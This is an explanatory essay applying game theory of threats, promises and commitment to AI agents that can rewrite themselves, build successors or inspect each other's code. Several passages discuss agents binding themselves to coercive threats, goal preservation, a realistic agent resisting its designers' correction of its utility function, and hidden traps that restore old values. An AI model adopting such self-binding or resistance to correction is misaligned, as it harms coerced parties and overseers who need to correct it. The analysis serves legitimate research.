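# Credible Commitments and Threats Between AI Systems That Can Rewrite Themselves, Build Successors and Inspect Each Other

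## What makes a threat or promise believable

A party that makes a threat or promise says it will do something, unpleasant or pleasant, depending on what another party does, and hopes to change the other's choice. Whether this works depends on credibility, the degree to which the other party has reason to believe that the speaker will follow through. Threats and promises are central to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists and strategists worked out much of the theory of credibility in the 1950s and 1960s with unions, firms and nuclear powers in mind, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that negotiate and act for different owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists commitment and trust among seven factors behind failures between AI agents. The ability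 to bind oneself helps with both cooperation and coercion, and the paper covers problems with both under that heading: inefficient outcomes, where agents miss gains they could have shared, and threats and extortion.

Many threats would hurt the party that makes them if carried out. Workers who strike lose wages, and a country that retaliates can end up at war. Once such a threat has failed, carrying it out achieves nothing, since its only purpose was to prevent an act that has now happened. A rational party would not carry it out, and anyone who foresees this has no reason to give in. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) treats this implausibility as the threatener's central problem.

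The classic, counterintuitive answer is that a threatener can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. As Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining*, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Game theorists use the term commitment for binding oneself to a course of action so that departing from it becomes impossible or carries a penalty. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

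### A game with one threat

In an example with two players, Target holds 10 units of something both value. Threatener demands 4 of them and threatens harm if Target refuses. If Threatener carried out the threat, Target would lose 8 units and Threatener would lose 1.

| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | 4 | 6 |
| Target refuses, Threatener carries out the threat | −1 | 2 |
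| Target refuses, Threatener backs down | 0 | 10 |

We can solve this game by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. If Target refuses, Threatener gets −1 by carrying out the threat and 0 by backing down, so it backs down. Target can work this out in advance, so it knows it will get 6 by giving in and 10 by refusing. It therefore refuses, and the threat gains Threatener nothing.

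This result does not follow from Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, which does not rule out the threat. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. A strategy here is a full plan, including what to do in situations that may never come up. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic argument for the concept. If all the players believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would rationally do something else, so they could not all go on believing it.

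Leaving randomised plans aside, the threat game has two Nash equilibria. In one, Threatener plans to back down if Target refuses, and Target refuses. In the other, Threatener plans to carry out the threat if Target refuses, and Target gives in. The second is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing only its own plan. Target gets 6 by giving in and would get 2 by refusing. Threatener gets 4 whatever it plans to do after a refusal, because Target doesn't refuse. But this equilibrium depends on a plan that Threatener would drop if Target did refuse.

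The economist Reinhard Selten closed this gap in 1965 with subgame perfection. It requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning the rest of the game from any point, including points nobody expects to reach. After a refusal, only Threatener's choice remains, and carrying out the threat is the worse option, so only the equilibrium with refusal is subgame perfect. Myerson traces this line of work back to Schelling: Selten had remarked a year earlier that the cooperative game theory of the time assumed away the problem of commitment.

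In a research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation draws the same conclusion about one-shot threats in general. It argues that rational agents do not carry out such threats against each other, because nobody believes them.

### Giving up the option to back down

Threatener can remove its own option to back down by building a device that does the harm automatically if Target refuses, and showing it to Target. Refusal then leads straight to (−1, 2), so Target gives in and gets 6 rather than 2. Losing the option raises Threatener's payoff from 0 to 4.

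A less drastic way to make the threat believable is to attach a forfeit to backing down. If Threatener would lose more than 1 by backing down after a refusal, it prefers to carry out the threat and get −1, so the threat survives backward induction. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

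The trick fails unless the seller sees the bet and understands it. Even then, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. A commitment by contract therefore holds only when the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons never to renegotiate. Vague terms also weaken a commitment. Once a threat has failed, both sides want a way out, and a target who sees a loophole beforehand will expect the threatener to use it.

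A threat also has to be a conditional commitment, meaning that what the agent commits to do depends on what the other agent does. If Threatener bound itself to do the harm no matter what, Target would end up with −2 after giving in and 2 after refusing, so it would refuse. Every threat therefore contains a promise to hold back if the other side complies. In this game Threatener has a reason to keep that promise, because doing the harm would lower its own payoff by 1. But Target might reasonably doubt a promise not to return later with a second demand.

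Target can also bind itself. If Threatener can see that Target has already made giving in impossible, Threatener earns −1 by committing to the harm and 0 by staying quiet. Target can also protect itself by being unreachable. Schelling points out that a kidnapper who cannot contact the family cannot expect a ransom. Refusing to give in helps Target only before Threatener has committed, because afterwards it brings on the harm. If both sides bind themselves without knowing that the other has done so, the payoffs are (−1, 2). This is the danger in a commitment race, where each side hurries to commit first.

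### How likely is likely enough

Target need not be certain that the harm will follow. Let *p* be the probability, in Target's estimate, that Threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. Refusing is then worth 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 8*p*. Giving in is worth 6. Target gives in when

6 > 10 − 8*p*, that is, when *p* > 4/8.

The same reasoning applies to any demand *d* and harm *h*. Target gives in when *p*, the probability that the threat is carried out, is greater than *d*/*h*.

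That condition doesn't include what Target holds or the harm Threatener would suffer by carrying out the threat, which matters only because it affects *p*. A threat can therefore work even if it would hurt the threatener more than the target, as in Schelling's example of threatening to smash an old car with a new one. A small demand backed by a large harm can work even if Target thinks the threat is unlikely to be carried out. A demand of 1 with a harm of 8 works once *p* passes 1/8, and raising the harm to 40 lowers the threshold for the original demand of 4 to 1/10. But the size of a threat can make people doubt it, and when the demand exceeds the harm, no level of credibility is enough.

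Threatener also faces a threshold. Suppose it loses nothing by binding itself but doesn't know whether Target will give in. If Target gives in with probability *q*, a binding threat has an expected payoff of 4*q* − (1 − *q*), which is better than doing nothing when *q* exceeds 1/5. Threatener can therefore gain on average by committing to a threat that will fail almost four times in five, and Target loses 8 each time it fails.

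Ellsberg's four techniques for making a threat plausible enough fit this calculation. Two of them, binding oneself irrevocably and putting up a forfeit, change what Threatener will do after a refusal. The other two, making the victim unsure what would be rational and appearing (or being) irrational, raise *p* without changing what Threatener actually stands to lose.

Credibility can also arise less deliberately. An agent that deals with others repeatedly can earn belief by doing what it said it would do. People also punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Subgame perfection predicts that the second player accepts a tiny share, yet people typically refuse unfair splits. The Effective Altruism Foundation treats such a refusal as equivalent to carrying out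 a one-shot threat, and suggests that AI systems trained among other agents might acquire similar habits. But it also notes that AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger.

### Promises have the same weak point

The standard model here is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium each player gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

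If the two players move in turn, the second can promise to cooperate if the first does. But once the first has cooperated, the second would get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it would defect. The first player foresees this and defects. The promise fails for the same reason as the threat, because the player who made it won't want to carry it out when the time comes.

Here too, a forfeit of more than 2 for breaking the promise makes cooperation the second player's best reply. Without such a forfeit, the first player can still risk cooperating. Suppose it expects the second player to keep the promise with probability *r* and to answer defection with defection. Cooperating is then worth 3*r* and defecting is worth 1, so the first player cooperates when *r* exceeds 1/3.

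Unlike a successful threat, a successful promise has to be carried out, so the promiser must give something up when it works. This makes the power to promise easy to undervalue. Schelling observes that corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because without it they would struggle to borrow money. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither has a way to make that promise binding.

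Splitting a deal into small steps sometimes makes promises more believable. Suppose two parties each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole amount. If they alternate small payments instead, neither risks more than one instalment, and each can stop as soon as the other cheats. Threats can be split in the same way. A recipient may not believe a donor country's threat to end all aid, but may believe a threat to cut a little for each misuse of funds.

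### Why rational parties fight anyway

In the simple game, when nothing is hidden, a threat either works or is never made, so no harm occurs. Yet wars and strikes happen often. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks how this can happen between parties who reason without mistakes.

Fearon starts from the point that fighting wastes something, which leaves room for a deal. Suppose two parties have $100 to divide, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so any peaceful split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *w* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of fighting to A and B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any share for A between *w* − *a* and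 *w* + *b* to a fight. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the total cost of fighting, so the more destructive the fight, the more deals both sides would prefer to it. This leaves the question of why rational parties would fail to reach any of them.

One reason two sides fight instead of agreeing on a split is that they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both sides in the $100 example are sure of victory, each values the fight at $80 and no split satisfies both. Sharing what they know would fix that, but a weak party gains by posing as a strong one, so statements alone are not very convincing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Signals that require some sacrifice,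 such as mobilising troops, are more convincing because a less resolved state might not want to send them, but they can also start the war.

Fearon's other main explanation for war is the inability to commit, which can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can credibly promise not to. Preventive war arises from the same problem when power shifts over time. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 30% now and will be 70% from the next period on. Each period's prize is worth 1, the winner of a war takes every prize, the parties discount each later period by a factor of 0.9, and war costs B 2. If B fights now, it expects 0.7/(1 − 0.9) − 2 = 5. If it waits, A will be strong enough to take 0.9 of every later prize, so even if A concedes the whole of the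 first prize, B gets only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. B therefore attacks. A permanent 60–40 split in B's favour would have given B 6 and A 4, while war gives A at most 3. Both would prefer the split, but A cannot bind itself to honour it once it is strong.

Fearon's remaining candidate is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. He finds it less compelling because parties can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other matters, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. That is plausible because a lottery offers the same gamble as a fight without the destruction, but only if the loser can be trusted to accept the result.

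### What three abilities of AI systems change

Self-modification is an agent's change to its own values, decision procedure, code or weights. The simple game assumes that, after a refusal, Threatener still has the preferences and options it started with. An agent that could edit itself might add 2 to the value it places on punishing a refusal. Punishing would then be worth 1 to it and not punishing 0, so the threat would be credible under backward induction. A similar edit could make a promiser value keeping its word by more than the 2 it gains from cheating. Humans can only approximate this. Schelling remarks that the option of feigning vengefulness is probably most available to people who really are vengeful. However, an agent able to rewrite itself once may be able to change itself back.

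A successor is an agent that an earlier agent designs or trains to act after it or in its place. Using a successor removes the assumption that whoever makes a threat also decides whether to carry it out. People already delegate threats to other agents. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because its reputation in later accidents depends on following through. The motorist has to find an insurer with suitable incentives, but an AI system that builds successors could try to design one that likes carrying out threats or keeping promises, even if the system itself never did.

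Inspection means examining another agent's code, weights or internal computation rather than its past behaviour. In the simple game, Target cannot see Threatener's plan and has to guess *p* from Threatener's incentives. If Target could read the plan and knew it was final, it would believe a real commitment and dismiss a bluff. Inspection could also expose some of the private information that can lead to war in Fearon's account. When each side can read the other's program, each can make its own choice depend on what it reads. This makes possible a program equilibrium, a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. But an agent that has read a program may still not know what the program's owner will do. The Effective Altruism Foundation imagines two robots that read each other's source code and then each press a button, though neither has proof that the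 code it read controls the other's hand.

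## Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit itself has three ways to make a threat or promise binding without outside help. It can change what it values, change how it makes decisions based on its values, or remove its option to go back on its word. Any of these can make an otherwise empty threat believable, but only if the agent cannot secretly undo the change later.

### Three ways of binding oneself from within

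Threatener could edit its values to add a bonus *b* for carrying out a threat that Target has refused. Any *b* above 1 makes Threatener want to carry out the threat, because doing so otherwise lowers its payoff by 1. If Target sees the edit and gives in, Threatener gains 4 by its original values and never receives the bonus.

A bonus above 5 makes a refused threat worth more to Threatener than a successful one, which gives it a reason to make demands that Target will reject. If the bonus is small, Target can refuse the demand and then offer a smaller amount that Threatener would still prefer to carrying out the threat. When *b* is 2, for example, carrying out the threat is worth only 1 to Threatener, so Target could refuse the demand for 4 and then offer 1.5 to be left alone. To prevent this, Threatener would also have to make itself dislike offers made after a refusal.

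Target can edit its values too. If it attaches a penalty of more than 4 to giving in, it prefers to refuse even when the harm is certain, because giving in is then worth 6 minus the penalty, which is less than the 2 it gets by refusing. A Threatener that sees this gains nothing by threatening.

Alternatively, Threatener can keep its values and change its decision procedure, the rule it uses to choose. Under the usual rule, Threatener compares the available acts at the moment of choice, so it backs down after a refusal. Under another rule, it compares complete plans before the game begins and sticks to the best one. If Target can see the plan and responds to it, a plan to carry out refused threats is worth 4 and a plan to back down is worth 0. With this rule, Threatener carries out the threat after a refusal even though it still counts the result as a loss of 1.

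Threatener can also delete the code that would let it back down, leaving only a routine that does the harm when Target refuses, whatever Threatener wants by then. This method handles surprises worst. Suppose carrying out the threat turned out to lower Threatener's payoff by 3 instead of 1. An agent with a bonus of 2 for carrying it out would back down, because its net payoff from doing so would be −1. An agent that had deleted the option to back down would still carry it out. An agent following a plan would do whatever the plan specified for that case, if the plan covered it.

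### Choosing preferences in order to bargain

The idea of choosing one's preferences for strategic reasons is older than its application to AI. *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (Raub, 1990) models this choice as a game of its own, in which players choose which preferences they will act on in an underlying situation such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

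In the version above, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and cooperating with one yields 3. A player that lowers the value it puts on that 5 by more than 2 will prefer to cooperate with a cooperator. It will still defect against a defector, because defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Game theorists call these Assurance Game preferences. If both players adopt them, and each can see that the other has, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and each gets 3. A player that openly kept its old preferences would get 1, because the other player would defect.

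Raub shows that, under rather general conditions, everyone choosing preferences of this kind is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by choosing differently. The new preferences do not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Cooperation also requires each player to expect the other to cooperate.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of humans. They represent an AGI's values by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In most cases, they argue, an AGI will want to change this function only if it expects to do better by its old function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can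 at least partly observe the function. They take the basic case from Omohundro (2008), who suggested that an agent might deter attacks by adding to its utility function "a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly".

In one bargaining example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find it extremely bad to receive less than $80 can probably get $80, but if both agents have this preference, they can't agree and get nothing.

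An AGI could protect itself from blackmail in the same way, by making itself hate giving in. But it would need a definition of blackmail, and Miller and colleagues doubt it could easily find one. A player who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who asks for $50 seems reasonable. Ordinary sellers also withhold things, as a barista does with coffee until the customer pays. If the definition were too broad, the AGI could no longer bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

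An agent that binds itself to honesty can also end up worse off. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows that it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. If everyone knows that the AGI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AGI loses it half the time. If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, its announcements carry no information and the attacker always raids. If losing the castle counts as a loss of 10 and a raid as a loss of 2, the AGI loses 5 on average when it cannot lie and 2 when it can.

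Miller and colleagues also consider many AGIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where a slight disadvantage is fatal. Each could gain by replacing a little more of its original goals with values that make others treat it well. They predict that the survivors would have nearly identical utility functions and would have abandoned almost everything they first cared about. The AGIs could agree to limit such edits, but each could cheat by making a change that only one useful neighbour could see. The prediction depends on extreme assumptions, including a total failure to coordinate, but it shows that an agent that gives up some of its values to gain credibility has less left to bargain for.

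### Undoing the change

An agent that can add a bonus can probably also remove it. Suppose Target thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Threatener has hidden a mechanism that restores its old values as soon as Target refuses. Target then expects Threatener to carry out the threat with probability 0.4. Refusing is worth 10 − 8 × 0.4 = 6.8 to Target and giving in is worth 6, so Target refuses and the threat fails. With that much doubt, Threatener could extract at most 3.2.

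If Threatener has hidden no such mechanism, the refusal gives both agents their worst payoff, −1 for Threatener and 2 for Target. Sincere commitments that look reversible are therefore dangerous to both sides.

Promises are sometimes more robust than threats. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn, a promise only has to be more than 1/3 likely to be kept. A promise with the same 0.6 chance of a hidden reversal still works, because it is 0.4 likely to be kept. This result depends on the payoffs, and different payoffs could favour the threat.

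Reversing an edit may also lower Threatener's payoff. Threatener gains only 1 by backing down, judged by its old values, so a reversal that loses it more than 1 is not worth making. This loss works like the forfeits in the previous section.

Self-modification also weakens reputation as a reason for agents to keep their word. Miller and colleagues point out that an AGI that publicly broke a promise could then edit itself so that future partners would believe it. It would have less to lose by cheating, so others would trust its record less. Once everyone knows that an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious.

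### What would make a change last

The most direct remedy is for Threatener to give up the ability to edit itself. It could add its bonus and then delete the software that made the edit possible. It would also have to destroy any saved copy of its old self and any means of rebuilding the editor, and convince Target that it had done all this. Afterwards it could not correct its own mistakes. If Threatener values the ability to edit itself at more than 4, the threat is not worth losing that ability.

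An agent could also lock in a commitment using something outside itself. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, discusses automatic devices simple enough for outsiders to understand, such as the systems the Soviet Union apparently built to ensure nuclear retaliation with minimal human involvement. Such a device does not depend on what its builder later wants. But a clever builder might have arranged the surroundings in advance so that the device would fail, and a simple trigger cannot represent a complicated agreement or deal with unforeseen events. Weather anomalies, for example, have contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. Contracts that outsiders enforce are more flexible, and a later section covers them.

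The remaining possibility is that an agent that judges by its new values has no reason to give them up. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, examines this possibility for nuclear deterrence. A country that wants to minimise harm can prevent an attack only if it would retaliate, but after an attack retaliation would only add to the harm. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that the country should adopt a disposition to retaliate and act on it against its own preferences. MacIntosh argues that it should change its preferences instead. In his example, preferring to retaliate has a 0.99 chance of saving 100 harms and a 0.01 chance of causing 100, an expected saving of about 98. A country that wants only to minimise harm therefore has a reason to adopt a preference for retaliating if attacked.

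MacIntosh argues that a rational country would keep the new preference after an attack, even though the preference has failed in its purpose. The country acquired it as a means but now wants retaliation for its own sake, and it can only consult its current preferences when it considers whether to change back. A Threatener with a bonus of 2 would likewise keep the bonus. It expects 1 from keeping it and carrying out the threat. If it removed the bonus, it would back down, which its current values rate at 0.

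MacIntosh adds that the country should come to prefer retaliating only against attackers that its readiness to retaliate could have deterred. In the threat game, a Threatener with this kind of preference would spare a Target that could not have given in, whatever Threatener did.

### Goal preservation

Omohundro also argued that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. This gives a modified Threatener a reason to keep its bonus, but it seems to give an unmodified one an equally good reason never to add it. The difference is that adding the bonus changes what Target does, while removing it after a refusal brings no such benefit.

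*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the goal-preservation argument. At every step, the agent chooses an action in the world and can replace its policy or utility function with any other for the next step. Whether it preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does in the model | What this implies for a Threatener with a bonus |
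|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | Adopts a function that gives every outcome the top score | It drops the bonus for something easier to satisfy |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming that modifications will not affect its behaviour | Is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself | It may lose the bonus by accident |
| Realistic | By its current function, taking into account how its modified self would behave | Makes only modifications that keep its behaviour optimal by its original function | It goes on acting as the bonus requires |

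Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic agent does not, because its future self would no longer care about winning at chess. So an agent has reason to keep its values only if it judges changes by its current values and foresees the effects of those changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent keeps its values after every sequence of observations, including ones it thought unlikely, such as a refusal.

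But the proof assumes that an agent's modifications do not affect what it observes. Threatener adds its bonus to make Target notice and behave differently, so this edit falls outside the model. The theorem therefore does not establish whether an agent would bind itself, but it does support the claim that a realistic agent, once bound, stays bound after a refusal if nobody will react to a further edit.

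Even self-endorsing values may not last when others can still react. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. A stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They accept because, by their shared values, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed, in two voluntary steps, to a universe without paperclips. It could have protected itself by including in its new values a ban on any later change that would be a loss by its original values. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust the first change, because the old values would still have had influence.

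Self-endorsement also doesn't protect an agent from changes it does not choose. The old version of an AGI might plant a virus that restores its original values after a set time. The new version would not want this, so Miller and colleagues expect it to use resources to search for such traps. Other agents will worry about the traps too, and a later section considers how an agent could prove it has none. Self-endorsement can also be dangerous when it works. As Everitt and colleagues note, a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, so a Threatener that had bound itself to a harmful threat would resist having the bonus removed.

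### Decision procedures as commitments

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory of rational choice, recommends the act with the best effects and holds fixed everything that the act does not cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how this exposes an agent to blackmail. In its example, a researcher who can perfectly predict an AI system from its source code builds a virus that would cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the system is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, a system that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not have released it if the system were going to refuse.

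A causal decision theorist can foresee this. If it has the chance before the researcher obtains its code, it will rewrite itself to refuse, because the edit causes the researcher to read different code. According to Soares and Fallenstein, if it could choose any decision procedure, it would become an agent that does whatever its earlier self, judging by causal effects at the moment of the rewrite, would have wanted it to do. This agent is nicknamed "Son of CDT", and Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that any agents it later creates also treat the moment of the rewrite as special.

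That moment matters because the rewrite cannot affect predictions based on older information. Suppose the researcher already has a copy of the original code when the system gets the chance to edit itself. A system that reasons causally concludes that the edit cannot change what the researcher infers from the old copy and would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. The system therefore declines to edit itself, the researcher predicts this, and the blackmail succeeds. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such a system might pay $49 million to avoid the edit. Anyone who kept an early version of an AI system would be in the researcher's position.

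Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this with two changes. The agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, without first updating on what it has observed. It also treats its choice as determining what its algorithm outputs wherever that algorithm runs, including in a predictor's copy. Functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) likewise has the agent ask which output of its decision function would have the best results. Either kind of agent refuses to pay even when the researcher has the old code, because it reasons that the old code would reach the same decision.

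Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such an agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, since it already acts the way it would have wanted to bind itself to act. They criticize causal decision theory for recommending its own replacement. They also argue that binding oneself case by case takes foresight and resources, and that information should never leave a rational agent worse off. In the threat game, an ordinary Target is worse off for learning that Threatener has bound itself, and would have done better if it had been unreachable. An updateless Target with a policy of refusing has less reason to make itself unreachable.

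An updateless Target may still give in if it expects Threatener to ignore its policy. Let *k* be the probability that Threatener binds itself even though Target's policy is to refuse. Refusing is then worth 10 − 8*k* to Target. If a policy of giving in always attracts the threat, it is worth 6, so the theory recommends refusing when *k* is below 1/2 and giving in when *k* is above it. Target has to use the estimate of *k* it had before it observed anything, even if that estimate was bad.

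Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* presents a modified version of the best-known objection, a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. It can see a live bomb in the left box, while taking the right box only means some hours of cleaning. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box on seeing it. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because agents with that policy almost never find a bomb in it. But this agent has found one and will burn to death if it takes that box. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, calls this kind of recommendation "insane". A Threatener that gives up 1 to punish a refusal it had thought almost impossible is in a milder version of the same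 position.

Some causal decision theorists also see nothing wrong with a theory that recommends binding oneself today and breaking free tomorrow. Schmied offers a compromise in which an agent keeps the ordinary theory of rational choice but makes one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The recommendations are then practically the same, and nobody has to call walking into the bomb rational. The date of this commitment hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail, but it could matter for software, because others could make such predictions from old copies still in circulation.

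Functional decision theory also has a technical gap. It needs a description of how the world would differ if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares assume this description is available and acknowledge that nobody knows how to derive it from observation. The description is hardest to supply when the other party is only somewhat similar to the agent, or predicts it only roughly.

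### Showing the disposition to others

An agent gains from its decision procedure only if others can tell which procedure it uses. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a traveller dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only in return for $1,000 payable in the city. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A causal decision theorist would not pay once safe, so it cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves it behind. A functional decision theorist would pay, and it is rescued only because the driver can tell that its promise is honest.

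In the threat game, suppose Target reads Threatener's disposition correctly with probability *a*, and gives in whenever it thinks Threatener would carry out the threat. A Threatener that carries out refused threats has an expected payoff of 4*a* − (1 − *a*). One that backs down has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *a*), because Target sometimes misreads it and gives in. Carrying out refused threats is the better policy only when *a* is above 5/9. Below that, an updateless Threatener would choose to back down.

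Leskelä argues that adopting a particular decision theory or moral value does not by itself make an agent's commitments credible to outsiders. An agent could rewrite itself to be easier to read, but an inspector would struggle to rule out that the agent had secretly changed something in its environment beforehand.

### What current AI agents can change in themselves

Most current AI agents consist of a language model and surrounding software, called scaffolding. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and the scaffolding supplies it with instructions, tools and stored notes. An agent with the right permissions can edit its notes, standing instructions and scaffolding. If it also has access to its weights and enough computing power, it can fine-tune them by training the model further on chosen examples. These edits correspond only loosely to the three kinds of self-binding.

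A note such as "always carry out a threat if the demand is refused" is a weak commitment because it doesn't change the model, which can decide to ignore the note when it reads it later. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a note is closer to an observation than to a change of policy. Standing instructions may carry more weight, but the model can ignore them too. A change to the scaffolding can delete an option, for instance by running a script that acts without calling the model, though an agent that could install the script can often remove it.

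Fine-tuning comes closest to a change of values, but current models have no separate utility function to which anyone could add a bonus of exactly 2. Fine-tuning can also have side effects, and later training can weaken the intended change. Leskelä expects advanced systems to remain messy and opaque if developers keep using present methods, so early systems might be poor at committing themselves even if they were superhuman in other ways. Researchers could estimate *p*, a measure of how well any of these edits binds an agent, by giving later sessions a good reason to back down and counting how often they still follow through. Even a high estimate would hold only while the operator left the agent alone, since an operator with a backup can restore the old notes, code or weights whatever the agent now prefers.

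## Agents that can build successors

An agent can make a threat or promise believable without changing itself by handing the decision to another agent that would follow through. Schelling (1960) gives the example of extortionists who send sadists to collect their money, because a victim has little reason to hope that a sadist will hold back after a threat has failed. A delegate acts for its principal in a particular interaction, but much the same game theory applies to successors. Economists developed most of that theory by studying firms and their managers.

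### Delegates with different goals

Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) showed that a firm's owner can gain by paying a manager for something besides profit, as Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) recount in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner openly adds a bonus of 3 per unit to the manager's pay, that manager makes 6 units, the rival cuts back to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. The owner can recover the bonus by lowering the manager's salary. But if both owners offer bonuses, each chooses 2.4 per unit, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns only 11.52.

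Similarly, in the threat game, suppose Target appoints a delegate that suffers an extra loss of 5 if it gives in. This delegate refuses even if the harm is certain, just as a Target that had edited its own values to dislike giving in would. A Threatener that sees the delegate therefore doesn't make the threat.

Threatener can also appoint a delegate that gains 2 from carrying out a refused threat. If both sides appoint these delegates without knowing what the other is doing, Target's delegate refuses, Threatener's delegate carries out the threat, and both principals get their worst payoffs. In the table, Threatener's payoff comes first.

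| | Target decides for itself | Target's delegate loses 5 by giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener decides for itself | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Threatener's delegate gains 2 by punishing a refusal | 4, 6 | −1, 2 |

A principal that delegates keeps its old values, unlike an agent that edits its own. After a refusal, Threatener still counts the harm as a loss of 1 and will want to stop its delegate if it can.

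### What the other side can see

Delegates can support cooperation as well as threats if their contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can then become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between delegates. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would help one party without hurting another.

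In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player could appoint a delegate that loses 3 whenever it defects against a cooperator. If another such delegate cooperates, this one gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. It still defects against an ordinary delegate, so a player who appointed an ordinary one would get 1 instead of 3. Mutual defection remains a second equilibrium under this simple contract, but more elaborate contracts can remove it. The theorem doesn't single out fair outcomes. In the threat game, giving in and refusing without harm are both Pareto optimal.

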